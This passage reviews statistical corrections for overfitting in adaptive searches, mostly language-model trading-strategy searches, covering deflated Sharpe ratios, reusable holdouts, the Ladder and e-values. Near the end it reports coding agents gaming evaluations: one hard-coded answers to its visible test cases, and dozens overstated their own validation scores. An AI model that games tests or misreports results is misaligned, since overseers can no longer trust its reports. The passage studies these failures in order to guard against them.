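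Combining several tests doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Santoni and colleagues grade strategies with a score that includes Hansen's test, the DSR and the probability of backtest overfitting. The score's rank correlation with later results was 0.013 (permutation p-value 0.40) on market data they had not used to develop it. They note that few strategies in that sample had any advantage left to detect, so this is weak evidence against the score.

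### Permutation tests and the deflated Sharpe ratio

A permutation test and the DSR can also give very different results for the same search, as they do for the sixteen million rules. The best rules have p-values from 0.0001 to 0.016, but their DSRs under the 2014 formula are between 0.31 and 0.80, all below the usual pass mark of 0.95.

For four-signal rules, the DSR is 0.48, which means the hurdle is almost equal to the winner's t-statistic of 8.64. If the rules' scores differed only through sampling error, the formula would put the hurdle at about 5.1 and the winner would pass easily. But the average squared t-statistic across the rules is about three, compared with one in the shuffled data. The formula attributes all this extra variation to luck, but much of it probably came from real differences between the rules in that period. A permutation test breaks the link between signals and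 returns before measuring the variation due to luck, so real differences don't raise its hurdle.

The permutation test also doesn't require normally distributed returns, a formula for skewness and kurtosis, or an effective number of trials. But it requires exchangeability, the complete pipeline, and enough computing power to repeat the search. The Reality Check needs less computation, but only the DSR, of the three methods, doesn't need the other trials' full return series.

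## Searches that learn from their own results

A researcher who tests 72 settings of a momentum rule can list them all before seeing any data. This isn't possible when a language model proposes a strategy, is given its score and then proposes another, because a different first score would have led to a different second strategy. In this kind of search, which statisticians call adaptive, the data affect which strategies are tested and how many, as well as which one is selected.

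An extreme example shows why a trial count may then be too weak a correction. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 rules that buy or sell on a coin toss, using five years of data. The best has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.46. The researcher then adds one more rule, an equal mix of the 500 or so that made money. Those rules have an average t-statistic of 0.8, and because their luck is independent, the t-statistic of the mix is about

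$$0.8\sqrt{500} = 18,$$

or a Sharpe ratio of 8. The mix has no skill. The trial record correctly lists 1,001 trials, but the expected maximum for that number is only about 1.5. The formula treats the last trial as one more random draw, when in fact the researcher built it from the results of the other thousand.

A permutation test that repeats the whole search would detect this, since the search would build an equally impressive mix from shuffled data. However, repeating a language model's search 999 times takes a lot of compute, and the model may have memorized the real history but not the shuffled versions.

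### Limiting what the search can learn

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they use one test set many times. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which a researcher had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The researcher chose 500 features whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

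Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the researcher and the test data. The researcher can use the training data freely. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, the program works as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the test data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training answer.
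3. Otherwise it returns the test answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The researcher therefore learns almost nothing about the test data except when a model has overfitted the training data. The noise limits how much any single observation can influence the answers. In the simulation, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four percentage points.

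The guarantee assumes independent observations from a distribution that doesn't change. For 100 questions, ten of which use up budget, the theorem requires about 55 million observations to keep every error below five percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. Five years of daily returns provide only 1,260 observations, and they are not independent.

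In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant who combines random submissions, as in the coin-toss example, can create an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of test cases. Under the Ladder, the worst possible error is of order $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly rises with $k$.

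The proof is based on counting the possible sequences of feedback. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.01, there can be only about a hundred improvements, so the participant learns little more than their timing and size. Each possible sequence leads to one particular next submission. A Bonferroni correction for all those submissions is valid because the complete set doesn't depend on the test data.

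The Ladder is weaker when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A firm that runs ten agents against the same test data and compares their results has the same problem.

### What adaptive search costs in Sharpe ratio

The counting argument also works for trading, and it doesn't require independent returns, only a valid p-value for each rule. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter Ladder that tells the search only whether each model beat the best so far. If the seventh improvement comes somewhere in 50 submissions, and the first submission always counts as an improvement, the number of possible histories is at most

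$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}.$$

A one-sided Bonferroni test at the 5% level then requires a t-statistic of 5.8, or a Sharpe ratio of 2.6 over five years. For 50 rules listed in advance, a ratio of 1.4 would be enough. The higher threshold protects against the worst possible search, but it still assumes that the model has no information about the test period from other sources.

Most searches are probably much less harmful than the worst case. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude-based research agents eight machine-learning tasks and found little overfitting. Agents that received only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as those that saw full scores. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the best models from descriptions of 32 tokens (word fragments), which suggests that these models did not depend on accidental details of the validation data. However, when agents had access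 to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

This is encouraging for tasks with thousands of test cases and strong patterns, but it is weaker evidence about trading, where even a good strategy's daily profit is small compared with the noise.

### A hurdle inside the search

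In November 2026, Gençay applied the hurdle of the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) throughout a language model's search, whereas the August search had applied it only at the end. The software recalculated the expected maximum after every trial. A candidate became the new leader only if it beat the previous leader and cleared the hurdle. When the search ended, the final leader had to clear the hurdle again, or the search reported no discovery.

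| Type of search | Searches | Searches reporting a strategy | Later 95% intervals excluding zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hurdle | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Without the hurdle | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The last column is based on the Sharpe ratio on data the search had not seen. For searches that reported no discovery, it uses the strategy they would otherwise have reported. Among searches without the hurdle, the median later ratio on US stocks was −0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 5. The one strategy that cleared the hurdle had a later ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

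The refusals therefore look reasonable, but the intervals typically extend about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so a mistaken refusal would have been detectable only if the rejected strategy was very good. No search contained a planted strategy with real skill, so the experiment can't show how many good strategies the hurdle would reject.

The hurdle was also less strict than the results suggest. Clearing the expected maximum means having a DSR above 0.5, not the usual 0.95, and the best of 100 independent worthless trials clears it in about 44% of searches. Only one of the 37 searches passed, probably because the candidates were repetitive and many lost money, both of which keep the best score low. A more varied search might pass much more often. The coin-toss mix, with its Sharpe ratio of 8, would also have cleared the hurdle, because the hurdle depends only on the number and spread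 of the scores.

The main practical benefit was that searches could stop earlier. In three searches with GPT-4.1, the software stopped once the hurdle had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each. A full search of a hundred candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Stopping early saves money but can miss good strategies, a loss that Gençay did not measure. The hurdle is the average best score from a search of worthless strategies, so the best strategy so far will often fall below it early on, even if the model would have proposed a strong one on its fiftieth attempt. Stopping early is sensible if good strategies are rare or tend to come first, but when a search has a realistic chance of finding one, it is worth spending the extra $1.70.

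### How average trials lower the hurdle

As the section on trial records showed, near-copies of an average trial lower the hurdle, so a search with a hurdle inside it can make its own test easier. To find the effect of a single trial, write the hurdle as $B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores so far and $K(N)$ the factor for the number of trials. Suppose the search adds one trial whose score exactly equals the average. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the divisor in the variance rises from $N-1$ to $N$, so the spread changes by the factor

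$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2N}.$$

The other factor, $K(N)$, is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows by a fraction $1/(2N\ln N)$ when $N$ rises by one. Adding the two changes gives

$$\frac{\Delta B}{B} \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right).$$

At 100 trials, one such trial lowers the hurdle by 0.4%, and thirty in a row would lower it by about 9%. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

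The trial need not be exactly average. If its score is $d$ standard deviations from the average, the same calculation gives a change of

$$\frac{d^2-1+1/\ln N}{2N}.$$

At 100 trials, any score within 0.88 standard deviations of the mean lowers the hurdle, and about 62% of normally distributed scores fall in that range. The other 38% raise it by more, so the hurdle still rises slowly in an ordinary search. Dilution becomes a problem when a search produces many average candidates, either because it has learned that doing so helps or because it keeps proposing small variations.

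Gençay measured the effect by replaying twelve recorded searches and inserting 30 near-average candidates after the thirtieth trial. This lowered the hurdle by a median of 0.18 in annualised Sharpe ratio. There is little evidence that the language models exploited this on their own. When GPT-4.1 was shown a hurdle that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it was shown only the scores. With three searches in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

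One defence is a floor on the variance, fixed before the search. Gençay set it at 0.12, based on earlier searches, and this reduced the median fall from 0.18 to 0.05. But a variance of 0.12 is a standard deviation of 0.35, while sampling error alone gives 0.45 over five years. A search that dilutes its record until the variance falls to the floor would face a hurdle of 0.88 after 102 trials, which is high enough for only about 23 independent trials. Raising the floor to match the sampling error would fix this, but would be too strict for strategies that all share the same market risk.

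The other defence is a hurdle that can rise but never fall. It stopped the dilution completely in the replayed searches, but one early mistake has a permanent effect. Suppose ten trials over five years have produced a hurdle of 0.70, and a coding error then gives the eleventh a Sharpe ratio of −3. The hurdle jumps to 1.6 and stays there. Gençay also points out that a researcher whose best result so far is promising has a reason to avoid unusual ideas, because an extreme score could raise the hurdle permanently.

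### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Both problems disappear if the search can use old data freely but each proposal must pass a test on returns that arrive later. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if someone checks it every day and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, because every check is another chance for a proposal to pass by luck.

E-values avoid this by measuring evidence as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, apply them to research agents. The test starts with one unit of imaginary capital and each day bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it that the strategy will make money. Let $Y_t$ be the day's return after costs, divided by a scale chosen in advance and cut off at −1 and 1. After $t$ days the capital is

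$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1+\lambda Y_s).$$

If the expected value of $Y$ is never above zero, the capital can't be expected to grow. If the bettor stops when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, the expected capital is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% test, the strategy must grow the capital from 1 to 20, and the researcher may check every day for as long as they like.

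When an agent tests several strategies, each receives a share $\pi$ of the total error allowance $\alpha$ at registration, and its threshold becomes $1/(\alpha\pi)$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent could give half of the allowance to its first strategy, for a threshold of 40, and a quarter to its second, for a threshold of 80. The agent doesn't need to know how many strategies will follow, as long as the shares never add up to more than one. Abandoning a strategy does not return its share, and changing a setting creates a new strategy that needs its own share.

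Benhamou and colleagues tested this with an agent that watched 32 series of coin tosses and registered the ones with the best recent results. It registered about ten series in each of 3,000 simulations, although none of the series had any skill.

| Rule for accepting a strategy | Simulations with at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| Repeated checks for a p-value below 0.05 | 93.1% |
| E-value of 20 for every strategy | 18.4% |
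| E-value threshold based on each strategy's share | 1.8% |

### How long fresh evidence takes

For small returns, the logarithm of the capital grows by about $\lambda\mu-\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ a day on average, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $Y$. The best choice of $\lambda$ is $\mu/\sigma^2$, which makes the growth half the squared daily Sharpe ratio. Over a year this adds up to $SR^2/2$, so the typical time needed to reach the threshold is

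$$\text{years} \approx \frac{2\ln\big(1/(\alpha\pi)\big)}{SR^2}.$$

| True annualised Sharpe ratio | One strategy, threshold 20 | 24 strategies with equal shares, threshold 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 years | 34 years |
| 1.0 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 2.0 | 1.5 years | 3 years |

These times assume the ideal bet size, which nobody knows in advance. Benhamou and colleagues instead divide the capital equally among five bet sizes. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, this can lengthen these times by up to about three years.

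Their simulations with planted skill show similar delays. With 24 strategies, the test detected an advantage of 14.4% a year before costs in 70% of simulations, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. It always detected an advantage of 28.8%, typically after four years, and never detected one of 4.8%. On market data from 2015 to 2026, the test accepted none of 24 calendar rules, and the highest capital any rule reached was 1.93. Only two of the 24 had a positive average return, so this result provides little evidence about the test's power.

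Even a strategy that passes may no longer be profitable, because the capital includes gains from years ago. The cut-off at −1 can also understate losses from crashes. A strategy that gains 1% in 19 months out of 20 and loses 19% in the other has an average return of zero. If no crash occurred before registration, the scale might be set at 1%. The crash would then count as a loss of one unit instead of 19, and the worthless strategy would probably pass.

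### What papers on language-model trading report

Few published studies use any of these methods. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on language models and trading, of which 75 contained a trading test. Of these, seven reported a result adjusted for multiple testing, and another 23 reported a number of trials without adjusting for it. In 13 of those 23, the number covered only repeated runs of one configuration, while the other ten gave the number of candidates searched. Only five papers included trading costs, some control for the model's memory of the test period, and a trial count.

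The median test lasted 12 months. Among the 13 papers that stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median ratio was 2.0. On one year of data, the best of about 25 independent worthless trials would also have a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 on average.

None of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed used a multiple-testing correction, but their sample left out papers mainly about searching for predictive signals, where such corrections may be most common. Zhang's percentages describe one curated collection of papers, which language models coded, although a second coder agreed on the trial category in 89% of the papers it checked. Zhang also sells the kind of research tools that the audit recommends.

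*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such tool and reports the results of about two dozen research campaigns. In its current form, a language model writes hypotheses in a fixed format and separate software tests them. The software rejects near-duplicates, tests at most three candidates on a validation period, and uses a final holdout period only once. Most campaigns found nothing. For example, four of the 232 daily trading rules in one grid passed the first stage, and none passed the second.

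One strategy from a language model reached the holdout. It sold insurance against falls in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, using options that expired the same day. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the discovery period, 3.34 in validation and 0.26 in the holdout, so Zhang rejected it. That was sensible, but it doesn't prove that the strategy was worthless, because the validation and holdout periods each lasted only about six months. If the ratios are annualised, each has a standard error of at least 1.4, and the fall from validation to holdout is only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference.

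Zhang counts two findings as survivors: stocks with a larger share of trading away from exchanges had lower later returns, and stocks that fell sharply on days of market-wide crashes tended to recover. The evidence for the second is weaker than that label suggests, because the campaign's registered hypothesis was the opposite, that price moves would continue, and the recovery was found after that hypothesis was rejected.

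The single-use rule also appears to let a researcher test a different candidate on the same months after seeing the first result, because the software marks the holdout as used only for the candidate already tested. The holdout would then become a test set again, and its results could guide the search.

### Coding agents and other searches

The same problem can occur outside finance when an agent repeatedly revises its work and reports the best score. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from 32 of them. It developed its methods on results from six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error for a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

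More validation cases reduce the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures how far the validation score of an automatically improved program exceeds its score on new cases. On one benchmark, the excess was 12.7 points with 64 validation cases and 5.2 with 256. On another, it fell from 4.5 points to zero. Quadrupling the cases would halve the sampling error, so these reductions are at least as large as expected.

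A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can have causes other than selection. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents and could check them against a few visible cases. Eleven attempts finished development with scores of at least 90 but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them hard-coded the answers to its two visible cases. The hidden cases also tested parts of the specification that the visible ones didn't cover, so much of the gap may reflect unfinished work. *OWE-Bench* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the same gap for a fixed reference design. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded the reference's by 0.107 on the reward scale, and about half of that excess was related to building size.

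Leakage can also inflate the scores that agents report. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) asked agents to predict futures returns and compared the correlation each agent reported from its own validation with the correlation on hidden data. Of the 162 agents, 39 overstated the correlation by more than 0.2. These included 26 of the 28 agents that chose validation days at random, whose scores were inflated by the leak from overlapping 20-day labels described earlier. Among the 115 agents that kept the days in time order, the typical reported correlation was about right.

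Coding agents have an advantage over trading agents because people can write new tests today instead of waiting years for new returns. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each proposed update before collecting a fresh sample to test it on, and divides the error allowance among the updates.

When new tests are impractical, the agent can receive less feedback from the old ones. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tell the agent only which change, if any, they accepted, and correct for every possible sequence of these decisions. In their experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Other acceptance rules had false acceptance rates of up to 20.7%, while theirs had no false acceptances and ended with almost the same accuracy as the best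 alternative.

The protection makes improvements harder to detect as the search goes on. Suppose there are 10,000 test cases and two versions of a system disagree on 10% of them. A single test could reliably detect an improvement of about 0.8 percentage points. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the improvement would have to be about 3.1 points under Sun and colleagues' formula.

Their experiment used independent cases from a fixed data set, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on market returns. The e-value study did plant real advantages in market data, but for a fixed set of rules rather than a search run by an agent. There is therefore still no test of how often these safeguards would make an adaptive trading search miss a good strategy.
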